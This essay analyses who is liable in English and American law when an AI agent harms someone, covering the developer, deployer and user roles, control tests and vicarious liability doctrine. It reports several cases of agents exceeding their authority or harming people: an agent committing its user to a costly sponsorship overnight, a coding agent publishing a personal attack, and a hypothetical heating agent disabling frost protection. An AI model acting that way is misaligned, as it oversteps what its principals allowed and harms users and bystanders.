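# Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm and developer, deployer and user each controlled part of it

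## The three parties and what it means to answer for another's wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps itself, and acts through tools such as email, payments or computer code. Three parties are usually involved. The developer trains the model, or builds an agent on someone else's model, and supplies it to others. The deployer is the business that configures the agent, gives it tools and permissions, and puts it into use. The user is the person or firm that gives it a particular task. Sometimes the agent harms someone outside these three parties, and a court has to decide who pays.

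Courts will mostly have to do that with rules older than the technology. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology, expects existing principles of contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) to govern most harms from AI. Vicarious liability seems closest to the problem. It makes one person liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard case is an employer who is liable for a delivery driver's careless driving.

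### How one instruction becomes many actions

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which engineers call scaffolding. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts the capabilities scaffolding adds into planning, memory and tool use. The agent breaks a large task into smaller ones, keeps what it needs in external storage, and calls other programs to search the web, read a company's data or make a payment with the user's credentials.

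Two examples from Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) show how an agent differs from a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email still decides whether to send it. But an agent asked to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without asking again. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. Liability gets difficult because the harm so often lies in the agent's solution rather than in a goal that anyone set.

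Yao recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The user bore that loss. In another of Yao's cases, the harm fell on a stranger. A software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom, including to blog, and had not read the post beforehand.

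### The supply chain

Reed and colleagues trace the chain from the developer, through one or more deployers who adapt the model to a particular use, to the user, and then to a fourth party they call the recipient. The recipient experiences the agent's action but had no part in producing it. In a liability claim, the recipient is the claimant.

Knowledge is spread unevenly among the three parties. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not what people will do with them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing about defects introduced by the developer or deployer. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only from the way one party's component interacts with another's, so nobody could have seen them before the agent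 was in use.

More than three parties can be involved. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, also count the company that hosts the model and the suppliers of tools and data. According to Gabison and Xian (2025) in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, firms that sell agents mostly take their models from other companies or adapt open-source ones. An agent may well have two developers, then, one for the model and one for the product.

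The labels can also confuse anyone who reads EU law alongside English and American writing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. The Act's "deployer" is the party Reed and colleagues call the user, and the Act has no separate name for the business in the middle, which adapts the system for others.

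One party can fill two roles. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that used a web browser to order groceries and book restaurants and flights, because it supplied the agent directly to the public. A firm that configures an agent for its own staff is both deployer and user, as is a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent at home. Because the roles describe what a party did, a court that wants to use them has to identify the functions first and then who performed each one.

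### The points of control

A point of control is any place where a party can direct, limit, watch or stop the agent. Some of these are instructions, which *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes as a ranked "prompt stack". The developer's baseline rules are at the top, and neither deployers nor users can override them. The system prompt comes next and contains the standing instructions a deployer uses to adapt the model to its own purpose. The user's request comes last and operates within both. The parties cannot fully see one another's layers, so an agent can act on a combination of instructions that no one has read together.

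Other controls limit what an agent can do regardless of its instructions. For example, an agent without payment credentials cannot pay for anything. The usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Point of control | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's general abilities and tendencies | Developer |
| Baseline rules and safety filters | What the agent should refuse, whoever asks | Developer |
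| System prompt | Standing instructions for this particular use | Deployer |
| Tools and permissions | Which systems the agent can reach and what it can change there | Deployer |
| Monitoring and approvals | Who sees the agent's steps, and which steps wait for a person's consent | Deployer, sometimes together with the user |
| Task instruction | The goal | User |
| Off switch | Whether a task, an agent or access to the model stops | User for the task, deployer for the agent, developer for the model |

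Products and contracts can divide control differently. A developer that sells a finished agent may fix the list of tools itself, and the user of a personal assistant is often the one who gives it access to a mailbox or bank account. Still, the user generally has the least control. Cheong and colleagues point out that control is spread over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the surrounding software, and that the user can neither observe nor modify any of them.

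One solution is to match liability to the table, row by row. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something close to this. A register would record which participant holds each layer of a system, and the participant that controls a layer would answer for a failure in it. A downstream business would not become responsible for layers beyond its control just because it was recorded as the system's owner. This approach works well enough when one layer has plainly failed, but much less well for the interaction risks that Reed and colleagues describe, where the model, the permissions and the instruction may each look acceptable alone.

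### Direct and vicarious liability

An injured person can try to hold each of the three parties liable by either of two routes. The first, direct liability, is liability for one's own breach of duty. A business may have chosen an unsuitable worker without reasonable checks, or failed to supervise a worker reasonably. American lawyers call these faults negligent selection and negligent supervision, and Gabison and Xian treat both as possible when a business takes on an AI agent. A supplier of a defective product may also be directly liable, even if it took care.

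A defendant can be vicariously liable without breaching any duty of its own. Lord Burrows (2023) explained in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB*, a UK Supreme Court decision, that the duty belonged to the person who committed the wrong, and that the defendant is liable although it committed no wrong itself. In the United States, the doctrine as it applies to employers is also called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". English courts were applying the doctrine by 1697, when one held a master liable for a fire that a servant had lit carelessly, although the master had told the servant how to light it properly.

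Reed and colleagues object that placing the whole regulatory burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a serious objection about regulation, but it has less force against vicarious liability, because employers have always been liable for carelessness that they did not know about and had forbidden. Their liability depends on their relationship with the worker.

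Traditionally, an employer answers for the wrongs of its employees but not for those of independent contractors. A householder who hires a roofing firm is not normally liable if a roofer drops a slate on a passer-by. The roofing firm is liable, because it is in business for itself and the roofer works for it. Courts once distinguished employees from contractors by asking whether the employer could direct how the work was done as well as its result. In *Christian Brothers* (2012), a case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, the UK Supreme Court found that test unrealistic because many employees have skills that nobody else in the company could direct. Control now means that the employer can direct what the employee does, not how. Yao describes the usual relation between a person and an AI agent in nearly the same terms, with the human controlling the "what" and the agent the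 "how". This similarity is one reason to consider applying the employment cases to AI agents.

English courts now ask two questions, which Burrows set out in *BXB*:

1. Was the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer one of employment, or akin to employment? Relevant features include payment, how integral the work was to the organisation, how much control the defendant had, whose benefit the work served, who could appoint and dismiss, and whether the role fitted into a hierarchy. A true independent contractor falls outside.
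2. Was the wrong so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of the employment or quasi-employment? It is not enough that the wrong would never have happened without the job. American courts ask a similar question under the heading "scope of employment".

A claimant has to succeed on both questions. In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation had raped one of its members. The elder's work was unpaid, but the organisation assigned it, could appoint and remove elders, and placed them in a hierarchy, so the relationship was akin to employment. The claim still failed on the second question.

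### Why anyone should pay for another's wrong

Burrows thought the two tests alone could settle the vast majority of cases, and kept the reasons for the rule as a final check for difficult ones. Cases involving AI agents are likely to be difficult enough to need that check.

In *Christian Brothers* the UK Supreme Court gave five reasons for holding an employer liable for an employee's wrong. First, the employer is more likely than the employee to be able to pay, and probably has insurance. Second, the wrong results from activity on the employer's behalf. Third, that activity is likely to be part of the employer's business. Fourth, the employer created the risk by giving the employee the work. Fifth, the employee was to some degree under the employer's control. Eleven years later, Lord Burrows wrote that a couple of these reasons have little force, if any. He reduced the rest to the core idea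 that an organisation that benefits from the work of a person integrated into it should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in doing that work.

North American courts put more weight on prevention. In *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the California Supreme Court gave three reasons for the doctrine. The first was to prevent the same wrong from happening again, and the others were to make compensation more certain and to place the loss on those who benefit from the enterprise. In *P.A.B. v. Children's Foundation et al* (1999), another abuse case, the Supreme Court of Canada likewise based the doctrine on fair and efficient compensation and on deterrence.

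These reasons tend to point to the same defendant when a human employee causes harm, but not when an AI agent does. The agent owns nothing, so the case for making someone else compensate the victim is as strong as it could be, but it doesn't show who should pay. Cheong and colleagues note that software has no assets or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability can deter harm only if it reaches a party who holds one of the points of control, and several parties do. Several parties also benefit, since the developer collects a fee, the deployer runs its business with the agent, and the user gets the task done. A court could hold more than one of them liable for the same loss, but it would first need a ground for holding each liable.

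### A burst pipe

Suppose a company manages a block of flats with a shop on the ground floor. It gives its tenants an AI agent that can operate the building's systems, including the heating. The agent runs on a developer's model. The manager wrote the system prompt, connected the agent to the heating controls and set its permissions.

One winter a tenant tells the agent to cut the heating bill. The agent switches off frost protection for the whole building, which normally turns the heating on near freezing point to keep ice from forming in the pipes. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins £100,000 of stock in the shop.

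The tenant did not mention frost protection or anybody else's heating. The manager did not ask for the protection to be turned off, though the permissions it had set allowed the agent to do so. The developer knew nothing about this building, and the shopkeeper had never used the agent.

A human caretaker could cause the same damage. An agency employs and trains him and supplies him to the manager, who gives him the keys to the boiler room and tells him what the job covers. The tenant asks him to get the heating bill down. He turns off frost protection for the whole block, and the same pipe bursts over the same stock. The shopkeeper can sue the caretaker for his own carelessness, and can then ask whether the agency, the manager or the tenant must answer for him. The shopkeeper cannot sue the AI agent, because software is not a legal person.

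## Whether anyone can be vicariously liable for what software does

On the leading English view, the building manager is not vicariously liable for what the agent did, although an employer can be for a careless caretaker, so the shopkeeper's claim would fail before the court considered who controlled the agent or whose business it belonged to.

### The missing wrongdoer

The objection runs as follows:

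1. Vicarious liability needs a wrong by someone else.
2. A wrong in tort is a breach of duty, and only a legal person can owe a duty. (Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies.)
3. An AI agent is not a legal person.
4. So an AI agent cannot commit a tort, and nobody can be vicariously liable for one.

The human caretaker breached his duty to the shopkeeper to take reasonable care with the heating. The software owed the shopkeeper no duty, so although the damage to the stock is the same, there is no tort for which the manager can be vicariously liable.

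The second step matters most, but it does not require a wrongdoer whom the victim could sue. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held an employer liable to a woman whose husband, a fellow employee, had carelessly injured her, although wives could not then sue their husbands in tort. The husband had still breached a duty of care to his wife, whereas an AI agent owes no such duty. The case therefore helps the shopkeeper only if a court will separate the careless act from the person who owes the duty, which is roughly what several of the writers discussed below want courts to do.

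The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted the objection in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Statement was published on 7 July 2026 and that the Taskforce is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce reasoned that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. It had taken this position in its draft and kept it after consultation. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, the six barristers who drafted the Statement, consulted a group of experts that included Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has proposed treating computers as capable of committing torts, but they did not adopt his idea.

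The Statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that there is little judicial authority on the subject. The Statement will probably still carry weight. Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Statement covers only harm that nobody set out to cause and excludes the formation of contracts by AI, so it does not settle whether the man whose agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos was bound by the deal.

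### What survives the objection

A business can still be vicariously liable for a person who misuses AI. Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that one person may be vicariously liable for another whose negligence led to the harm the AI caused. Suppose one of the manager's employees set up the heating agent and gave it power over frost protection without checking what that meant. If a reasonable employee would have checked, this one has committed a tort, and the manager is vicariously liable for it under the ordinary rules.

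Vicarious liability for human negligence covers more cases than it may seem to, because companies act through people, and someone always chose the tool, wrote the prompt or granted the permissions. It does not cover harm that follows from reasonable human choices. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) gives a medical example in which a clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool, the output is wrong, and the patient suffers. If the clinician was not negligent, as the defendant will argue, a vicarious claim based on the clinician's negligence also fails. Such cases are likely to become more common as agents get better and people have more reason to trust them.

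The second surviving route is the non-delegable duty, which the Taskforce added to the final version of its Statement. A party with such a duty may have someone else do the work, but it stays liable if the work goes wrong. The Taskforce's example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken on responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It would then have to try to recover some of the money from the developer.

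For hospital patients, then, the orthodox objection may make little practical difference. Most other people harmed by an AI agent are in a weaker position, because these duties are rare, as *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) stresses. Employers owe one to their employees, and such duties can also arise in schools, prisons and care homes. The UK Supreme Court set out their features in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. Lord Sumption looked for a claimant who was vulnerable or dependent, was in the defendant's care, and had no say in how the defendant carried out its task. A shopkeeper who occupies the ground floor of a building is not in the building manager's care in that sense, and would probably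 have no such claim over the burst pipe.

The NHS example also raises a difficulty when nobody has been negligent. Under *Woodland*, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise it, the party with the duty is liable when the contractor it gave the work to is negligent. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the tool still misread the scan, the court would have to decide what the hospital took responsibility for. If it was only that the people involved would take care, the patient loses. If it was that the scan would be read as well as a careful radiologist would read it, the patient may win, but only because the court has measured the software's output against the conduct of a careful human. A court that made that comparison would already have gone much of the way towards what critics of the orthodox view recommend.

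### Respondeat superior as an analogy

Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, accept that an AI system cannot commit a tort under present law, but object that a firm would therefore escape vicarious liability if it replaced its caretakers with AI agents. They think tort law should be "tech-impartial", so that victims keep the same rights when a new technology creates the same level of risk as the arrangement it replaces. They propose a statute that makes businesses vicariously liable for AI in commercial settings.

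Others think courts could apply vicarious liability to AI by analogy. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares treating an AI system as a product, an animal, an electronic person with its own liabilities, or something like a slave. Lior argues that the best analogy is an agent acting for a principal, which would make the principal liable under respondeat superior. On this view, the doctrine would give victims a remedy and give the industry settled liability rules under which it could keep developing.

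The choice of analogy changes what the shopkeeper has to prove. If the heating agent is treated as a product, the shopkeeper must prove a defect. If it is treated like a dangerous animal, the shopkeeper must prove that it is unusually dangerous, which is hard to do for a heating controller that is safer than the average caretaker. If it is treated like an employee, the shopkeeper only has to prove that it did something that would have been careless in a caretaker.

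The comparison with slavery is repellent but legally instructive, because Roman law dealt directly with the second step of the orthodox objection. Slaves were not legal persons, yet a master was liable for the business that a slave conducted with a fund called the peculium, to an extent that depended on what the master had authorised. If the slave committed a wrong, the master had to pay for it or hand the slave over to the victim. A legal system can therefore make one person liable for the acts of someone it does not recognise as a person. A legislature could plainly do this for software, but it is less clear that an English or American judge could do it without legislation.

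### The algorithm as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American professor of corporate law, has written a series of articles on the problem. One of them, *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021), opens with the death of Wanda Holbrook. In 2015 a robot at a car plant bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area where it was not supposed to be, and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not make the obvious claim that one of them had killed her, because a machine had done it. Instead, he had to find an earlier negligent act by a company that had indirectly led to her death. In 2019 the court dismissed the claim against one of the five without a trial, and none of the remaining defendants had settled when Diamantis wrote.

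Making the robot a legal person would not have helped much. Diamantis points out that an algorithm has no body to jail and no money to pay damages, that the change would require rebuilding a great deal of law, and that the algorithm might then be able to sue people back.

His alternative starts from the fact that a company cannot act by itself. The law treats employees' conduct as the company's, and Diamantis finds two reasons for this in corporate law: the company controls that conduct and benefits from it. Both reasons also apply to the algorithms a company runs. If the law counted an algorithm's conduct as the company's, the algorithm would not need to be a person, because the company already is one. The orthodox objection is about who committed the wrong, and on this account the company did, acting through its software much as it acts through its staff.

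*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) treats an algorithm as "employed" by a corporation that exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. On this account, the corporation is liable for civil or criminal harm the algorithm causes, just as it would be for harm caused by a human employee, and claimants and prosecutors can use existing rules. Diamantis thinks the matter is urgent because some corporations have noticed the gap in the law and are automating quickly to reduce their liability.

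The definition requires both control and benefit because benefit alone would cover far too many people, including a customer who gets a cheaper service because the company uses AI. Control alone would cover a hosting company that can cut off the servers but has no interest in the task. It is harder to decide what to do when more than one company meets both conditions. The manager of the flats and the developer each have some control over the heating agent and some benefit from it, and a court cannot work out from the word "substantial" alone how much is enough. Some critics think control over AI agents is too widely spread for respondeat superior to work at all. The model is also of little use against the tenant, who gave the instruction, because it was designed to hold corporations accountable.

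A year later, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) proposed criteria that any model of this kind should satisfy. The model should give developers and deployers efficient incentives, do justice to victims, be realistic to put into practice, and advance values that programmers hold, such as explainability. Diamantis describes the criteria as few but demanding, finds that most of the available models fail them, and treats the failures as lessons for finding a better one.

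By these criteria, which its own inventor set, the employed-algorithm model does well for victims, at least where one company plainly runs the software. It also does well on feasibility, since courts and prosecutors would be using rules they know. Its effect on incentives is less certain and depends on how courts would interpret "substantial" control. A company that can't tell in advance whether its control is substantial may take more care, or it may give up control to fall outside the definition, for instance by buying a finished agent and leaving the settings alone. The model does little directly for explainability, because a company that is liable regardless of how its algorithm reached a decision has no special reason to make that decision intelligible.

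### Judging the agent by its conduct

Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' torts, not for every loss their employees cause. So even if a company is liable for its software as it would be for an employee, someone still has to decide when harm caused by software counts as a tort.

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) gives the fullest answer. It covers machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, whose behaviour is partly learned and which nobody can fully predict. Negligence requires a person who took an unreasonable and foreseeable risk, and there may be no such person if the machine's behaviour was not foreseeable. Oddly, someone who sends a machine to do the driving may therefore not have to pay when it hits a pedestrian, even if it makes exactly the mistake that would make a careless human driver liable.

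Huberman therefore rebuilds vicarious liability with the machine in the employee's place. The machine must commit a tort, its relation to a "deployer" must resemble employment, and the tort must fall within the risks characteristic of the task it was deployed to do. To decide whether the machine has committed a tort, a court compares its outward behaviour with what the court would expect of a reasonable person. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and injures a pedestrian has been negligent if, and only if, a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. The court does not need to know what went wrong in the code. In the burst-pipe case, it would ask whether a reasonable caretaker, told to get the heating bill down, would have switched off frost protection for the whole block in winter. A reasonable caretaker surely would not have, and the shopkeeper can establish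 that without an expert in machine learning.

Huberman supports this with Abbott's example of a crane that drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In one version, a human operator misjudges where to put the frame down. In another, the operator does everything properly but the crane is defective and tips over. In the third, a computer operates the crane and misjudges the spot. Present law treats the computer's mistake like the defective crane, as a matter of product defect. Abbott thinks it belongs with the human operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and got it wrong in the same way.

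Huberman concedes that a machine has no intentions and so, on the standard philosophical account, does not act. He treats its agency as a legal fiction, which he defends on practical grounds with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person playing chess against a computer does best to treat it as an opponent that wants to win, rather than work through its program line by line, whether or not the computer really wants anything. A court deciding who should pay for an accident is in a similar position. Tort law also mostly judges outward conduct. A driver who does his best is still negligent if his best falls below the standard of a reasonable driver.

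The result is what Huberman calls a "pure legal agent", whose acts can make somebody else liable but which has no rights or liabilities of its own. Ordinary agency arises by consent, and the agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty. Huberman thinks both requirements exist because human agents have interests of their own that might conflict with the principal's. A machine has no interests of its own, so neither requirement is needed. Unlike a human employee, the machine cannot be sued by the victim, or by an employer seeking to recover what it paid the victim.

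Huberman responds to the orthodox objection by denying that the machine must owe a duty for its conduct to count as tortious. On his account, the judgement of the machine's conduct stands in for a judgement about the deployer, who does owe duties. A sceptic can reply that this is really a direct duty on the deployer to ensure that its machine behaves as a reasonable person would, with liability if it doesn't, however careful the deployer was. The shopkeeper would recover either way, but the label matters to the legal argument. A new and strict direct duty needs its own rules about who owes it and how far it extends, whereas vicarious liability already has the tests of control and integration, supported by a long line of cases.

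Another weakness is the reasonable person standard, which works for driving and for heating a block of flats because people do both. It is harder to apply to an agent doing something no person could, such as one that reads ten thousand contracts in an hour and misses a clause in one of them. Ramakrishnan counts this "baseline problem" among the objections to vicarious liability for AI, and would rather develop the law of negligence for companies that build foundation models.

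Diamantis's later article, *Reasonable AI*, replaces the reasonable person with an injury rate. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors engaged in the same activity, human and AI together. This standard has the merit of rising as algorithms improve, but it can give the opposite result from Huberman's. Suppose that careless heating settings burst a pipe once in every 10,000 winters across all buildings, whoever runs the heating, but only once in 20,000 when this agent runs it. Under Diamantis's standard, the agent is not negligent and the shopkeeper has no claim, although no sensible caretaker would have done what the agent did that night. Under Huberman's standard, the shopkeeper wins. A rate is better suited to a regulator deciding whether an agent should be on the market than to a court, since a human driver with an excellent record is still liable for the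 harm he causes by running a single red light.

Both standards apply to accidents, but many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, see a recurrent problem with applying those rules to current AI agents, which do not have intentions in the way that people do. For example, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce would hold a person liable in deceit for an AI's false statement only if that person knew enough about what the AI would represent and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about its truth. On that approach, the state of mind must be a human's, so Huberman's fiction would not apply.

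For harms involving several parties, the most important gap is that Huberman does not say who the deployer is. He uses the word more broadly than lawyers who distinguish developer, deployer and user. It may mean the user or a "distributor", which for him includes designers, manufacturers and retailers. The argument for holding the user liable is that the machine does the user's task, while to its maker it is only a product. Makers could be held liable instead because designers built in the tendencies the machine later displays, and because this would be a smaller step from current product law. Huberman leaves the choice to policy. Neither argument separately covers the business between maker and user, although it has the most obvious connection with the damage in the burst-pipe case.

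### Designing against harm, or making the agent liable

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Responsible AI Agents*, use agency law differently. They oppose legal personhood for AI agents and insist that human beings are responsible for what the agents do. Agency law has long dealt with the problems that arise when one person acts for another, such as an agent exceeding its authority or damaging the interests of outsiders, and they treat these problems as a list of harms for engineers to design against. They expect much of the control over agents to come from the way programs interact. For example, a payment service can reject an order that the user has not confirmed. In the burst-pipe case, the equivalent would be a heating controller that rejects an instruction to turn off frost protection below a certain outdoor temperature.

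That would have saved the stock, but a list of harms to avoid does not establish who pays when the design fails. In litigation, the list would mainly be useful as evidence, since a claimant could point to a known, inexpensive safeguard and ask why the defendant had left it out.

*How to Count AIs*, by contrast, would keep open the option of holding AI agents themselves liable. That answers the orthodox objection by supplying the missing legal person. But it is hard to identify which agent is the defendant, since software can run as a thousand copies and disappear within a day. The article therefore proposes a new kind of legal entity, run by AI agents and owned by humans, which would hold its own property and which a claimant could identify and sue.

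Personhood of this sort could help or hurt claimants. If the entity has committed a tort, a court could hold the business that used it vicariously liable without relying on a legal fiction. But owners are not normally liable for a company's debts, so a business might put its riskiest agents into an entity with very little money and leave victims to sue that entity. The outcome for claimants would depend largely on whether the law required the entity to hold enough assets or insurance to pay them.

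### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to present its chatbot as the responsible party. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, according to another page that the chatbot's answer linked to, because the airline did not refund trips already taken. Moffatt bought tickets and later applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

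Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was only part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies.

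The airline's argument was weak even on its own terms, because Air Canada would have been liable for a careless statement made at work by a human employee. A defendant could make a more careful version of the argument. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a developer, deployer or user can rely on a system's autonomy to argue that the machine acted by itself. An English defendant who accepts the Taskforce's reasoning can argue this in answer to a claim of vicarious liability, without having to say that the machine is a person.

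*Moffatt* does not rule out that defence, because the tribunal decided the case on the airline's own duty of care and did not treat the chatbot as anybody's employee. The decision does not bind other courts. It also depended on the relationship between a business and a customer who relied on what the business told him. The shopkeeper never dealt with the heating agent, so he has no similar relationship.

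English law would probably reach the same result by similar reasoning. Slaughter and May reports the Taskforce's view that a business may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it holds the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, and that a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website in that way. The Taskforce would assess negligence by looking at careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not at the output itself. Rivers said little about what Air Canada should have done differently. An English court that followed the Taskforce would ask that question, and a claimant who could prove only that the chatbot's answer was wrong might not succeed.

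### Present law, analogy or legislation

The claim that a deployer is liable for what an AI agent does because the deployer "controlled" it can mean any of three things, and each needs different support.

The first is about present law. If the Taskforce is right, English courts can now apply the tests of control and integration only to the people around the agent, not to the agent itself. They can use the tests to decide, for example, whether the technician who set the permissions was the manager's employee or worked for somebody else. American law has no settled rule either. Diamantis, who argues for liability, writes that the existing rules on corporate responsibility apply to algorithms "awkwardly, if at all".

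The second is an argument by analogy. A lawyer may urge a court to treat the relationship between a business and its AI agent as if it were employment, for the reasons that Lior and Huberman give. Judges do extend vicarious liability by analogy, as they did in England to relationships "akin to employment", but so far the worker in those cases has always been human. A court that accepted the analogy would have to get past the orthodox objection before it considered the facts about control.

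The third is a proposal for a statute. The objection does not apply to it, because a legislature can provide that a business is liable for its AI agent as if the agent were an employee. The drafter would still need the two tests to arrive at a workable definition of "its", because a statute along the lines Lim and Morgan suggest would have to specify whether the manager, the developer or both are liable.

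The shopkeeper's lawyer would therefore start with the manager's own negligence and that of its employees, which a court can already recognise. She would add the employment analogy as an alternative, in case every human involved turns out to have behaved reasonably.

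## Applying the control test: who could direct, limit or stop the agent

The shopkeeper's lawyer must identify an employer to argue that someone should be liable for the heating agent as an employer is for a caretaker. The developer, the manager and the tenant can each argue that the employer is one of the other two. Courts have faced the same problem with human workers for well over a century, and for much of that time they settled it mainly by asking who controlled the work.

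### The right to say how the work is done

Lawyers usually trace the control test to *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), a tax case. According to LawTeacher's *Yewen v Noakes* (2021), premises were exempt from the tax if a servant occupied them or someone lived there to protect them. The man living in this office building with his family was supposedly its caretaker, but he was also a clerk earning £150 a year. Bramwell, one of the judges, defined a servant as someone whose master can command how he does his work. In accident cases the same idea limited vicarious liability, since a customer who has no say in how a roofer fixes slates can do little to stop him fixing them carelessly.

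The right to control counts even if nobody uses it. *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (UK Supreme Court, 2024) discussed *White v Troutbeck*, in which a couple looked after a farm for an owner who lived abroad and visited only occasionally. The owner controlled almost nothing they did from day to day, but this did not matter because the owner had a contractual right to control their work and could have used it at any time.

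The 2024 case concerned whether part-time football referees were employees for tax purposes. A tribunal had found too little control because the company that engaged them could not step in during a match, however badly a referee was doing. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. The company's contracts imposed duties about conduct before and during a match, and it could refuse future matches to a referee who broke them. The court held that this was enough of a "framework of control", even though the penalty came after the match. It still sent the case back to the tribunal, because control is necessary for employment but does not prove it alone. The Australian lawyer Neil Foster notes that the judges applied a test from a case about trapeze artists, which is whether there is "lawful authority to command so far as there is scope for it".

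Nobody can direct an AI agent during a task that takes it four seconds, any more than they can direct a trapeze artist in mid-air. In both cases, someone may have written the rules beforehand and may be able to end the arrangement afterwards.

American courts have a more exact test. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out rules drafted by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, which courts often adopt. Section 7.07 makes an employer vicariously liable for a tort that its employee commits within the scope of employment. An agent counts as an employee, even if unpaid, when the principal directs the "manner and means" of the work or has the right to do so. "Agent" here means a person who has consented to act for someone else, so the section applies to software only by the analogy that Lior and others propose. "Manner and means" suits that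 analogy better than the wording of the 1958 version, which Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reproduces. That version referred to control over a servant's "physical conduct", and an AI agent has no body.

Under this formula, someone who can control only the result of the work, and not the means, has hired an independent contractor. The Supreme Court of California said so in 1970, in a case about writers for a production company called Lassie. Arizona's Supreme Court later adopted the Restatement's definition, and the case note *Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering, Inc. and the Role of Control* describes control as the primary test there now.

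English courts require less control. Since *Christian Brothers*, it is enough that an employer can direct what an employee does. This test is easier to satisfy but less informative, because a householder also tells a roofer what to do. An English court must therefore also consider other features of the relationship to tell an employer from a customer.

### The factors in *Borello*

A widely used American list of such features comes from the Supreme Court of California's *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989), a case about migrant families who harvested cucumbers for a grower. The right to control the manner and means of the work was still the most important consideration, and a right to dismiss the worker without cause was strong evidence of employment. The court listed eight further factors:

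- whether the worker has a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that line of work usually have supervision
- how much skill the work takes
- who supplies the tools and the place of work
- how long the work lasts
- whether pay is by time or by the job
- whether the work is part of the principal's regular business
- whether the parties believe they are employer and employee

No factor works mechanically, and their weight depends on how they combine.

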